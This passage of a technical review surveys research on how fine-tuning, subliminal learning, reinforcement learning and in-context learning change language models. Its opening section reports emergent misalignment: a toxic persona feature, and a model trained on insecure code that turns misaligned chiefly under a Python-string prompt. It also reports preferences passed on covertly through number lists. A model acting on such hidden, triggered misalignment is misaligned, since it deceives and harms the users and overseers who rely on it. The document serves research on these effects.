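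Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used sparse autoencoders to compare activations before and after fine-tuning in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. A "toxic persona" feature controlled the misalignment most strongly, and its activity predicted whether a model would be misaligned. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) traces features of this kind to web documents about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on model-written questions and answers based on their content did.

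The idea of a character explains why a model trained on bad medical advice would also praise dictators, a link that the size of the weight change would not have suggested. It doesn't explain why the model became bad in general, because an otherwise decent doctor who gives dangerous advice is also a character that fits the medical data. Soligo and colleagues' measurements suggest that training doesn't produce that character because the narrow change has to be larger, fits the data less well and is easier to disturb. They also identified what would have to change for training to produce it.

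The behaviour also depends on context in a way that a single character explains poorly. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. With 90% insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to the usual questions were misaligned, but the rate was 25% when an instruction asked for the answer as a Python string. Describing this model would require two characters and a rule for switching between them. In terms of weights, the insecure code changes a single set of parameters in a way that has more effect on prompts resembling the insecure-code examples, and the ordinary conversations counteract that change on other prompts. Some of this behaviour can remain after later training on good examples. When GPT-4o was trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations, it gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions,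 but the Python instruction still produced them about ten times as often, in 0.41% of cases.

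## Training on number lists: how unrelated data passes on a preference

In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from data with no apparent connection to it. In a typical experiment, researchers instruct a language model, the teacher, to love owls. They have it continue lists of random numbers and throw out any answer that contains anything other than numbers. They then fine-tune a student, a copy of the same model without the instruction, on the remaining lists. Afterwards, the student names owls as its favourite animal much more often than before.

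Cloud and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025, and others have since reproduced it with other animals. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used cats. Qwen2.5-7B named cats in 2.0% of its answers before training, and in an average of 67.7% after training on 10,000 lists from a copy of itself with a preference for cats. The same lists had almost no effect on four other sizes of Qwen2.5, where the rate changed by −3.7 to +0.7 percentage points.

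Training on unrelated data can also pass on abilities. *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes a student that got better at counting letters in words by training on a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated instructions. A student built on a different model scored 9.5%, about the same as a control student whose teacher had no special skill (9.3%).

### The one-step argument

The first-order rule partly explains why the effect depends on a shared starting point. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same weights, and fine-tuning then moves the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. Let J be the matrix of the outputs' parameter gradients on some input, with one row per output. On that input, the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes one step of plain gradient descent on half the squared difference, its weights move by

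student's step ≈ η·JᵀJ·Δ

The inner product of this step with the teacher's change is

Δ·(η·JᵀJ·Δ) = η·|JΔ|²

A squared length is never negative, so to first order the student never moves against the teacher's change Δ, whatever the input. It moves partly along Δ unless Δ had no effect on the teacher's outputs for that input. If Δ was a small gradient step that lowered some loss, such as the loss on questions about owls, the student's step lowers that loss too.

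In the two-weight network, one training step on (1, 1) moved the weights from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.6, 0.6). Suppose the updated network is the teacher, and a student with weights (0.5, 0.5) learns to imitate it on a different input, (1, 0). On that input, the teacher outputs 0.6 and the student outputs 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step moves the student's weights to (0.51, 0.5). Its output on (1, 1) rises from 1 to 1.01, slightly closer to the teacher's 1.2, although it never trained on (1, 1).

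If the student starts at (0.9, 0.1) instead, its output on (1, 1) is also 1, but its output on (1, 0) is 0.9, so imitating the teacher there lowers the first weight to 0.87. The output on (1, 1) then falls to 0.97, away from the teacher's. This student is mostly correcting the original difference between the two networks, which is unrelated to what the teacher learned. It would still become a copy of the teacher if it trained on enough different inputs, but number lists cover very little of what a language model does.

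The argument also assumes that Δ and the step are small, that the student uses plain gradient descent, and that it can match the teacher's outputs directly. But a student trained on number lists has only tokens sampled from the teacher's probabilities. Averaged over many samples, the next-token loss gives a similar result, with |JΔ|² replaced by the variance of the teacher's logit changes under the model's probabilities, which also can't be negative.

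The teacher and student may not need identical weights. For a network with one output, suppose the teacher trained on x′ and the student imitates it on x. The teacher's output at x changed in proportion to its kernel K(x, x′), and imitating this change moves the student's output at x′ in proportion to the student's own kernel K(x′, x). If the product of the two kernels is positive, the student's output at x′ moves in the same direction as the teacher's did. The kernels are equal when the models share weights, so the product is a square and can't be negative. It can be negative when the weights differ, but will usually be positive if the kernels are similar. The student also learns any difference between the models' outputs that existed before the teacher's training, so experiments need a control student trained on lists from an unbiased teacher.

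### Tests on digit recognition

The one-step argument doesn't guarantee that the student keeps moving in the right direction once its weights have changed. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested this on a small network with ten outputs for the ten digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher trained on handwritten digits using only the ten digit outputs. The student started from the same random weights and trained only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. Over 100 runs, the student then recognised 55% of digits on average, compared with 10% by chance.

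At each step, they compared the student's gradient with the gradient that would have improved its digit recognition. The alignment was very weak but persistent. The inner product was positive on 78% of steps, but the average cosine similarity was only 0.0075. In a network of this size, with about 270,000 parameters, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.002, either positive or negative.

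When Kitkana and Arora removed the aligned part of every step, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student matched the extra outputs as well as before. This confirms that the small aligned parts of many steps add up to the effect. It is weaker evidence of where the alignment comes from, since removing the part of each step that improves digit recognition would block almost any way of learning digits. A proposed remedy, keeping the student close to its original outputs early in training, lowered accuracy only to 49%.

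Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, explain the alignment with the learning-dynamics formula. The digit outputs and extra outputs use separate final weights, so training on one can affect the other only through the layers they share. If the teacher took a single step on one digit image, the student's digit logits for that image change by

ηη_T · MMᵀ · (the correction the teacher received)

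where η_T is the teacher's learning rate and M is the kernel linking the digit outputs on that image to the extra outputs on a noise image. A matrix of the form MMᵀ can't reverse the direction of the correction, for the same reason that |JΔ|² can't be negative. The analysis also predicts that more extra outputs let more information through and that noise works better than structured images, because it activates the shared layers more broadly. Li and colleagues' experiments agreed with both predictions. Over a full training run, however, the teacher's steps on other images add terms that can have either sign.

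### A steering vector in place of a weight change

In most of the language-model experiments, the one-step argument doesn't strictly apply, because the instruction to love cats changes only the teacher's activations, not its weights. Blank and colleagues' account helps extend the argument to these experiments. If the instruction acts like a fixed steering vector, and so like a change in biases, the teacher behaves like a model with slightly different parameters.

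To find the vector, the researchers averaged a model's activations on number prompts when it was given the cat instruction, then subtracted its average activations when it was given a neutral instruction. They measured the student's vector similarly, by subtracting the original model's average activations from the student's, with both models given the neutral instruction. The two vectors became closely aligned during training. For students trained on lists from a neutral teacher, the cosine similarity stayed at about 0.1.

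They then intervened on both vectors. Removing the teacher's vector while the teacher wrote the lists, but keeping the instruction, prevented nearly all the transfer. Lists from a model with the vector but no instruction still passed on the preference. Resetting the trained student's activations along its vector to the original model's values removed over half of the trait. Adding the student's vector to the original model also made it favour cats, though in Qwen less strongly than fine-tuning did.

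Fine-tuning on the teacher's lists favours this vector because adding it makes those lists more probable. Adding it to the original model lowered the loss on them from 0.727 to 0.682 per token, about a third of the reduction from the cat instruction itself. The vector changes both which numbers the model writes and which animals it names, so a student that learns it because it helps predict the numbers also acquires the preference.

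This account also predicts which preferences should transfer. Across 16 animals, preferences tended to transfer better for those that Qwen named more often when steered, with a correlation of 0.75. Steering had no effect for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, and none of these preferences transferred. Students also learned random vectors from steered teachers, without any recognisable change in behaviour. A trait can therefore fail to transfer even when the student learns its vector, because the vector has little effect on answers.

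Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, took sets of 30 traits and measured how training on each teacher's data changed the probability of all 30 answers. In 75.3% of cases, the log-probability of some other answer rose more than that of the teacher's own. For instance, training on data from a teacher told to prefer emerald could raise the probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". The one-step argument does not predict which related preferences will grow most, but steering with the teacher's vector predicted the pattern fairly well, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.81 across twelve settings.

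Other results count against the account. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found that students imitated a steering vector when the teacher had been steered, but not when it had been given an instruction. They took their vector from prompts such as "Tell me about cats" instead of number prompts, which may explain part of the disagreement. But they also trained a steering vector directly on lists from instructed teachers, with the model's weights frozen, and that vector didn't reliably pass on the preference.

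Steering vectors don't explain the digit experiment either. When Blank and colleagues let the student change only its biases, its accuracy stayed near chance. They also don't claim a complete explanation for language models.

### Low-rank training and the optimizer

The one-step argument describes plain gradient descent on all the weights, yet in Blank and colleagues' language models neither plain SGD nor full fine-tuning passed on a preference. Other experiments gave different results:

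| Experiments | Models | LoRA with Adam | LoRA with plain SGD | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B | transfer | none | none |
| Nief and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | transfer | transfer | none |
| Tang and colleagues | Pythia-160M | transfer | transfer | transfer, even with SGD |

Blank and colleagues traced the failure of SGD to a small fraction of the LoRA parameters, whose very large gradients dominated each step. Adam shrinks the updates to these parameters relative to the others. When they froze those parameters and scaled the updates to the rest evenly, the preference transferred without Adam's rescaling. Their SGD runs had reached a similarly low training loss, so two students can fit the same lists about equally well and still differ in what else they learn.

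However, Adam's rescaling removes the one-step guarantee, so Adam isn't always better at following the teacher. Suppose Δ is (0.1, 0.2) and the student imitates the teacher on the input (1, −0.4). Plain gradient descent moves the weights along (1, −0.4), which has a positive inner product with Δ. Adam's first step moves both weights by the same amount in opposite directions, along (1, −1), which has a negative inner product with Δ.

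In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that plain SGD worked about as well as Adam, a result that Blank and colleagues could not reproduce. But the rank of the LoRA addition mattered a lot. Students mentioned cats in 39% of answers at rank 8 and 1.4% at rank 128, compared with 9.5% before training. Other animals transferred best at higher ranks, and the effect disappeared under full fine-tuning. Nief and colleagues suggest that the rank affects whether a student learns the number statistics directly or learns the preference that goes with them.

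The effect also depended on whether the prompt began with Qwen's default instruction, which includes the model's name and opened every training prompt. At rank 64, students named owls in 21.4% of answers with this instruction and 1.0% without it. Switching on the LoRA addition only at the word "Qwen" recovered most of the effect for cats and eagles. Such a student has learned something closer to "favour cats after this instruction" than to a general preference for cats.

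Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) then showed in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that neither LoRA nor Adam is necessary for transfer, at least in a small model, though SGD needed a much higher learning rate than Adam. The larger models' failures under full fine-tuning may therefore reflect the training settings more than a general limit, but Tang and colleagues showed transfer under full fine-tuning only in Pythia-160M.

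### How much the two models must share

Tang and colleagues also tested transfer between different models. They counted a student as a success if it gave the animal a higher probability than every control student did. The table shows gains for successful students only.

| Teacher's and student's starting models | Successful students | Median gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
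| Pythia, same random weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different random weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same random weights, different training text | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo, different random weights, same training text | 48% | 3.4 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

The random weights here are those from before pretraining. Two models that started from the same random weights are different networks by the time fine-tuning begins, so only the "same model" rows meet the condition of the one-step argument. Transfer was much stronger in those rows, but it also occurred at above-chance rates in all the other rows. In Pythia, the strongest transfer between different models often required long training that also made the student worse at ordinary text.

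Blank and colleagues found no transfer between Qwen and OLMo in either direction. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that transfer between models is possible when the teacher answers prompts on many subjects, but such answers can carry more meaning than numbers do.

Some of the signal may be as simple as how often the biased teacher uses each number, which could partly explain the transfer between the small models. Tang and colleagues replaced every number in the lists with one drawn at random, matching only the teacher's overall number frequencies. In Pythia, these lists preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer within the same model, but in OLMo only 5% to 36%. In earlier experiments on larger chat models, shuffling the teacher's numbers between lists removed most of the effect. In those models, the signal must depend more on the order of the numbers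 or the prompt they were generated from.

### Rival explanations

Zur and colleagues proposed in 2025 that some tokens are entangled, so that raising the probability of "087" can also raise that of "owl". A model's last layer has fewer dimensions than there are tokens, so tokens have to share them, as the three features shared two neurons. But Schrodi and colleagues showed that transfer doesn't depend on entangled tokens, as Hadley and Gultepe recount. In Zhao and Zhong's comparison, measures based on entangled tokens predicted transfer only weakly, and often not at all.

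Schrodi and colleagues instead pointed to divergence tokens, the few positions where teachers with different traits would predict different numbers. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that leaving these tokens out of the loss removes most of the transfer. This fits the learning-dynamics formula, in which the push on the student comes from the gap between its predictions and the teacher's, and vanishes on average where the two agree. The finding locates the signal but doesn't explain why correcting a number should change a preference for animals. The steering-vector account tries to explain this, as does *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026), which proposes that small biases in the teacher's lists gradually move the student along a trait's direction.

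Hadley and Gultepe think of the teacher as something close to a random network, in which accidental features of the weights connect "owl" to certain numbers. A student with the same weights has the same connections, so training it on those numbers can also increase its preference for owls. To test this, they added random noise to most of the weights and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. This made the change in preference 1.9 times as large in Gemma and 1.3 times as large in Llama. If the signal depended on meaningful associations, such as cats having nine lives, the noise should have weakened it. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove accidental connections are the main cause in an unaltered model.

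But the connections can't be entirely accidental. On the random-network view, a teacher that prefers lions and one that prefers tigers need not produce similar lists. Zhao and Zhong found that the more alike two teachers' shifts in number probabilities were, the more one teacher's data tended to strengthen the other's trait. Five different models also showed the same broad groups of related traits, which would be unlikely if each model's connections were accidental.

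Xu (2026), in *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training*, studies what happens to the signal after the teacher's data run out. Adam keeps a running average of past gradients, which still contains a trace of those data. Xu copied only this average from a student trained on an owl-loving teacher's lists into a matching student trained on neutral lists. The second student's outputs were unchanged at first, but differences grew as it trained on other data. Plain SGD keeps no such average, so the teacher's data directly change only the weights.

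The trace's effect on behaviour also depended on later training. Xu continued training from the same point in three specially designed ways, and the effect on the preference for owls, measured as a difference in log-likelihood, was −0.658, +0.008 or +0.658. This explains how the influence lasts and why it can reverse, but not how it got into the number lists, so optimizer state could contribute in this way whichever of the other explanations is right.

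## Reinforcement learning: why so few weights appear to change

Reinforcement learning can greatly improve a language model's mathematics while leaving most of its stored weights exactly the same. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared ten models with the versions they had been trained from. Across the ten models, the training used seven algorithms, including DPO, which the paper counts as reinforcement learning. In each model, between 68.5% and 96% of the weights had not changed. The figure was 86% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had been trained for over 8,000 steps. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% of weights unchanged.

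The changed weights were spread across the layers, with a similar share in nearly every matrix. The updates to these matrices had an average rank above 99% of the maximum. A LoRA addition, by contrast, can change every entry of a matrix, but only along a few directions.

Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated the training from the same starting model, but froze every weight that had not changed the first time. The partly frozen models did slightly better than those trained without freezing. With DPO they averaged 41.9% on a set of reasoning tests, compared with 40.3%, and with an algorithm called PRIME they scored 72.2% on mathematics, compared with 69.8%. The final weights of the two runs all agreed to within 0.0001, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a weight that moved by only 0.00005 in the first run would count as agreeing even if it stayed still in the second.

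Separate runs also tended to change the same weights. When two runs differed only in their random seed, 60.5% of the weights that changed in one also changed in the other, compared with 36.7% expected by chance. Mukherjee and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning trains a small, partly reusable subnetwork and leaves most other weights untouched throughout training.

### Changes too small to store

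Developers commonly store language models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only about eight significant binary digits. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) points out that rounding erases an update smaller than roughly 1/256 of a weight's size.

For a weight of 0.02, the threshold is about 0.00008. If each step moves the weight by 0.000003, a typical amount in reinforcement learning, it takes about 26 steps in the same direction to change the bfloat16 value. Most training software keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights, in which these small updates add up, and rounds that copy to bfloat16 for each forward pass. Software that keeps the weights only in bfloat16 loses every one of these updates, so the weight never changes.

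Miahi and Belilovsky trained five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems. About 99% of the gradients were non-zero at each step, yet about 99% of the bfloat16 weights stayed the same. Adam helps explain this, because it makes most steps about as large as the learning rate, regardless of the gradient's size. At their learning rate of 0.000003, a typical step should change only weights smaller than about 0.0008, and roughly 95% to 98% of the weights in these models are larger.

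Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, measured the same updates in several number formats while training a 30-billion-parameter model:

| Format | Weights that changed between one update and the next |
|---|---|
| 32-bit | 99.46% |
| FP16, 16 bits with finer rounding than bfloat16 | 2.43% |
| bfloat16 | 0.61% |
| FP8, 8 bits | 0.07% |

Rounding can leave most weights unchanged even without reinforcement learning. In *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, Altaf (2026) fine-tuned small models with their weights stored only in bfloat16, and 77% to 98% of the weights stayed the same. When Altaf kept the weights in 32 bits, at most 0.001% stayed the same.

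Rounding also makes the subnetwork experiment less surprising. If a weight's bfloat16 value never changes, the forward pass uses its initial value throughout training, so freezing it there should make little difference. The experiment shows that these weights did not need to be updated, but not that their gradients were zero.

The copy of the model that generates answers uses the rounded weights, so the sparsity is still real there. Reinforcement learning often runs on separate groups of machines, some generating answers and others updating the weights. Miahi and Belilovsky, as well as Hu and colleagues, use the sparsity to send only the changed values between these groups. This reduces the data transferred by a factor of up to about 100 and gives the receiving machines exactly the same bfloat16 model.

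### What remains after allowing for rounding

Mukherjee and colleagues counted a weight as unchanged if it moved by 0.00001 or less. A fixed limit like this is unreliable because the gap between neighbouring bfloat16 values depends on the size of the weight. Near 0.001 the gap is about 0.0000076, so a weight can move to the next value and still count as unchanged.

*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead checked whether each weight's stored value had changed at all. Reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% for supervised fine-tuning. The most informative comparison is between two models trained separately from Qwen3-14B-Base that performed about equally well on mathematics. Reinforcement learning left 68.3% of the weights unchanged, and supervised fine-tuning left 18.8%.

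These percentages are lower than the 99% for a single step because small updates accumulate over a run. But if every weight kept moving in one direction, nearly all of them would eventually change. With steps of 0.000001, a weight of 0.02 would change after only about 80 steps. Yet one 1.5-billion-parameter model in Zhu and colleagues' set trained for more than 3,000 steps, and over a third of its weights were unchanged. Many of those weights must have moved back and forth, or in much smaller steps. Zhu and colleagues therefore argue that rounding makes the sparsity visible but cannot be its only cause.

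The sparsity depends on the size of the updates. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity disappeared. Developers seldom use such high rates in reinforcement learning, and Miahi and Belilovsky's runs became unstable at learning rates above about 0.000005. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2025) found that the total change from supervised fine-tuning was 10 to 100 times larger than that from reinforcement learning.

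The training data seem to matter too. Mukherjee and colleagues report that supervised fine-tuning on a model's own selected answers left 91.2% of weights unchanged in one case, while DPO on unfamiliar answers left only about 7% unchanged. They attribute the difference mainly to how close the training text is to what the model already writes. Removing the usual penalty for drifting from the original model made little difference, with 68.8% of weights unchanged instead of 69.8%. Some of the comparisons use published models, whose learning rates and training lengths may also differ, so they don't isolate the effect of the data.

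Overlap between the weights that different runs change also does not necessarily mean that the runs learned the same thing. Runs that start from the same model have the same small weights, and small weights are the first to show a change, so some overlap would occur even if the runs learned unrelated things. Runs can also change the same weights in different directions. For example, the changes (1, 1) and (1, −1) affect the same two weights but are perpendicular. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that the updates of different reinforcement-learning models are nearly perpendicular in almost every layer, which makes a shared subnetwork weaker evidence that the runs found the same solution.

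### Where the updates go

Zhu and colleagues' explanation has three parts. The model trains on its own answers, so each step changes its output probabilities only a little. The structure of the pretrained weights then steers these small steps away from the directions that matter most to the existing computation. Finally, rounding hides many of the smallest changes.

The middle part is their main claim, which they call learning "off the principals". Any weight matrix is a sum of rank-one matrices, and the strongest of these give its principal directions. Zhu and colleagues identified the weights that contribute most to these directions by rebuilding each matrix from its strongest rank-one parts and picking the entries with the largest values. Reinforcement learning visibly changed these principal weights less often than expected by chance. It also rotated the matrices' principal directions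 much less than supervised fine-tuning did.

Both results have simpler explanations. Principal weights tend to be large, so rounding hides more of their updates. A smaller update will also usually rotate a matrix's directions less, regardless of which weights it changes.

Zhu and colleagues also altered two layers of a 4-billion-parameter model before training, in ways that leave the network's function exactly the same. They rotated some attention matrices and compensated in others, and in one layer they also reordered the attention heads. After training, the positions of the weights that changed in those layers overlapped with those from an unaltered run only as much as expected by chance, while the overlap in the other layers stayed high. This is good evidence that the positions depend on how the weights are arranged and not just on what the network computes. But rotation also changes which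 weights are small, and reordering moves the small weights to new positions, so rounding alone could produce a similar result.

Better support comes from experiments that restrict which weights training can change. When Zhu and colleagues trained only the half of the weights they had classified as principal, the model learned more slowly and ended up less accurate. Freezing the large principal weights and training the remaining 70% or so worked about as well as full training. Rounding may also contribute, since the stored values of large weights take longest to change. Repeating the test in 32 bits throughout would show how much. Zhu and colleagues also tested PiSSA, a version of LoRA that starts from the principal directions. It gave no clear gain over ordinary LoRA and often collapsed at higher learning rates, which rounding does not readily explain.

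Some of Mukherjee's group have since proposed a different account. Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, start from a quantity called the diagonal Fisher information:

Fᵢ = average of (slope of log π(response) with respect to weight i)²

The average is over responses π that the model itself generates. A large Fᵢ means that the probabilities of those responses are sensitive to weight i. Zhang and colleagues prove that the expected gradient for the weight satisfies

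|gᵢ| ≤ s × √Fᵢ

where s depends on the training signal, such as how much the rewards vary. A weight with a small Fᵢ can therefore have only a small expected gradient unless s is large.

Many weights have a small Fᵢ because they affect all the likely next words in much the same way. Suppose "tea" and "coffee" each have probability 1/2 after "She drank a cup of". If increasing a weight raises both logits at the same rate, the probabilities don't change, so the weight contributes nothing to Fᵢ at that position. If increasing it raises one logit at a rate of 1 and lowers the other at the same rate, the weight contributes 1 to Fᵢ. In general, the contribution is the variance of these rates under the model's probabilities.

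Zhang and colleagues measured Fᵢ in a 1.7-billion-parameter model before any reinforcement learning, then trained only the weights with the highest values. Training 0.1% of the weights gave 85% of the improvement from training all of them, and training 5% gave 99%. Training the same number of randomly chosen weights gave much less improvement. Unlike the subnetwork in the earlier experiment, the high-Fᵢ weights were chosen without first completing a training run.

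This account is better at explaining which weights are worth training than which ones change. Adam can still update a weight with consistently small gradients in steps as large as any other weight's. A few weights are enough for learning, but this doesn't imply that ordinary training changes only those.

### A full-rank update on a nearly straight path

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, report that reinforcement learning follows nearly rank-one paths. This is compatible with the finding that its updates have nearly full rank, because the two ranks describe different things. Mukherjee and colleagues measured the rank of the update to a weight matrix. At every training step, Wei and colleagues wrote out the whole update to a matrix as one long row, then measured the rank of the table formed by these rows. If that table has rank one, the matrix has moved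 along a single straight line.

For example, suppose a 2 by 2 matrix changes by the following amounts:

| Step | Change since the start, as a matrix | The same change as a row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 1) |
| 2 | rows (2, 0) and (0, 2) | (2, 0, 0, 2) |
| 3 | rows (3, 0) and (0, 3) | (3, 0, 0, 3) |

Each change has rank two, the maximum for a matrix of this size. But every row on the right is a multiple of the first, so the table of rows has rank one.

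In three Qwen models trained on mathematics for 500 steps, Wei and colleagues kept only the movement along the main line for each matrix and preserved nearly all the improvement. The distance along it grew almost in proportion to the number of steps. They could therefore estimate the final weights from the first 15% to 20% of training. The table compares the accuracy of the estimated and fully trained models on MATH, a set of competition problems:

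| Model | Before training | Fully trained | Estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 48.2% | 71.5% | 71.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.0% | 85.5% | 85.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.9% | 88.5% | 87.4% |

Extending the line further was less reliable. The estimate for step 1,000 based on the first 125 steps scored 71.6% for the smallest model but 50.9% for the 4-billion-parameter model, which is lower than that model's score before training. The path is close to straight over a limited distance, and the right number of steps to observe differs between models.

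Cai and colleagues make a separate claim about the update matrix itself, which the distinction between the two ranks doesn't resolve. They kept only the strongest rank-one part of each matrix's final update and scaled it up to the size of the full update. On average, this recovered about 99% of the trained models' reasoning performance. As with the rank-one adapters trained on bad advice, one direction per matrix was enough to change behaviour greatly. Models trained by supervised fine-tuning needed many more rank-one parts to recover their performance.

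This is compatible with a full-rank update because rank counts every non-zero direction, however weak. A matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0.01) has rank two, although its second direction is a hundred times weaker than its first. Altaf found that real fine-tuning updates have a few strong directions and many weak ones, so they look almost like random noise on measures that count directions, but not on measures that emphasise the strongest ones.

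Rounding can also raise the rank of an update. Suppose the true update has rank one because it adds the same small amount to all four entries of a 2 by 2 matrix. If rounding hides the change in one entry, the remaining update has rank two. In the reinforcement-learning stage of OLMo 2 1B, a model with published training data, Altaf found that 52% of the entries had not changed. Only 3% of the update's directions were stronger than rounding alone could produce. A nearly full rank in such a case may be due more to the number format than to what the model learned.

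The main direction of an update can also be one in which the pretrained matrix was weak, rather than one of its principal directions. Rank-one paths and off-principal updates are therefore compatible.

### Equal changes with different effects

The number of weights that changed doesn't show how much a model's behaviour has changed, or in what way. By the first-order rule, the effect of a change depends on how it aligns with the gradient of the output with respect to the weights, so two changes of the same size can have very different effects.

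Altaf added random changes to the base version of the language model Qwen3-0.6B, matching the size of the model's real post-training update in every matrix. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 59.5% to between 4% and 6%, even when the random update had the same number of directions as the real one, with the same strengths. The real update produced a working assistant that scored 64.5% with its own prompt format.

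This also weakens Mukherjee and colleagues' proposal that reinforcement learning may preserve a model's earlier abilities because it changes fewer weights. A few badly chosen changes can do more damage than many harmless ones. Reinforcement learning also differs from supervised fine-tuning in the total size of its updates and in how closely its training text resembles the model's own output. Testing the proposal would require varying the number of changed weights while keeping the other two factors fixed.

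The size and shape of an update also don't show what the training rewarded. Altaf trained one model with DPO on 10,000 pairs of answers and another on the same pairs after swapping the chosen and rejected answers in a random half of them. The two updates were equally large and had nearly the same spread of strong and weak directions. On new pairs, the first model preferred the better answer 65% of the time, while the second did so 51% of the time, about the same as guessing.

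## Learning from the prompt: new behaviour with the weights fixed

Examples or instructions in a prompt can also change a language model's behaviour while its weights stay fixed. This is called in-context learning. For example, if a prompt lists the meanings of some invented words, the model can translate a sentence that uses them, although the words appeared in none of its training data. The model can't do this in a new conversation without the list.

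In-context learning tests the idea that learning is parameter change. The model learned nothing from the list of examples in its prompt if that idea is a definition, but counting improvement at a task from examples as learning means accepting that some learning changes only activations. The parameters still matter, because pretraining gave the model the ability to use such lists. Some researchers have looked for a middle position, in which reading a prompt amounts to an implicit weight update.

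### Gradient descent inside the forward pass

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that one attention layer can reproduce a step of gradient descent. An attention layer compares the current token's query vector with a key vector from each token in the context, then sums the tokens' value vectors, weighting each by how well its key matches the query. Ordinary attention applies a softmax to these match scores. Von Oswald and colleagues left this out, which makes the attention linear, and gave the layer regression examples, each with an input xᵢ and a target yᵢ.

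Suppose a linear model starts with all its weights at zero and takes one gradient step on the average squared loss over N examples. Its prediction for a new input x is then

(η/N) × sum of yᵢ(xᵢ·x)

A linear attention layer computes the same sum if its keys and query contain the inputs, its values contain the targets, and its output matrix multiplies by η/N. For example, suppose the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) have targets 2 and 4, and η is 1. One step of gradient descent moves the weights from (0, 0) to (1, 2), which gives a prediction of 3 for the input (1, 1). Attention computes ½ × (2 × 1 + 4 × 1), which is also 3, without changing any parameter.

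Von Oswald and colleagues then trained such a layer on thousands of random regression problems. Its weights matched the ones they had constructed by hand, apart from a difference in scale that doesn't affect the function. Deeper models did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer, and a modified form of gradient descent described them well. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that transformers trained on such problems instead use a second-order method, which takes the curvature of the loss into account.

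Von Oswald and colleagues limited their findings to small transformers and simple regression problems. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) gives several reasons not to extend them to language models. Language models train on ordinary text, not on long series of regression examples. At the size of LLaMa-7B, the hand-built key and query matrices would be more than 99.99% zeros, and the real ones are much less sparse. Full-batch gradient descent also gives the same result whatever order the examples are in, whereas LLaMa-7B's answers varied with the order of eight examples in the prompt, and varied more than those of copies fine-tuned with SGD or Adam.

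Shen and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaMa-7B on the examples they had used as prompts. The most likely next tokens differed more between the prompted and fine-tuned models than they did when the examples in the prompt were reordered. This is weaker evidence than the order test, because the most likely tokens also mostly differed between fine-tuned copies with different learning rates or training lengths. Shen and colleagues conclude that the equivalence is still an open hypothesis.

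### Rewriting a prompt as a weight change

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved a result that needs neither regression examples nor linear attention. In a transformer block, attention passes a vector to the feed-forward layer. Call this vector a when the model processes the query alone, and a + d when the context comes first. The first feed-forward matrix, W, produces Wa in the first case and Wa + Wd in the second. To get the second result from the vector a, we need to add to W a matrix M for which Ma = Wd. One such matrix is

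M = (Wd)aᵀ/|a|²

because aᵀa = |a|². The rest of the feed-forward layer then receives the same numbers as it would with the context. M is a column multiplied by a row, so it has rank one.

Suppose W = (1, 1), a = (1, 0) and d = (0, 2). With the context, the input is a + d = (1, 2), and multiplying it by W gives 3. Since Wd is 2, M is (2, 0) and the changed matrix W + M is (3, 1). Without the context, the input is a = (1, 0), and multiplying it by the changed matrix also gives 3.

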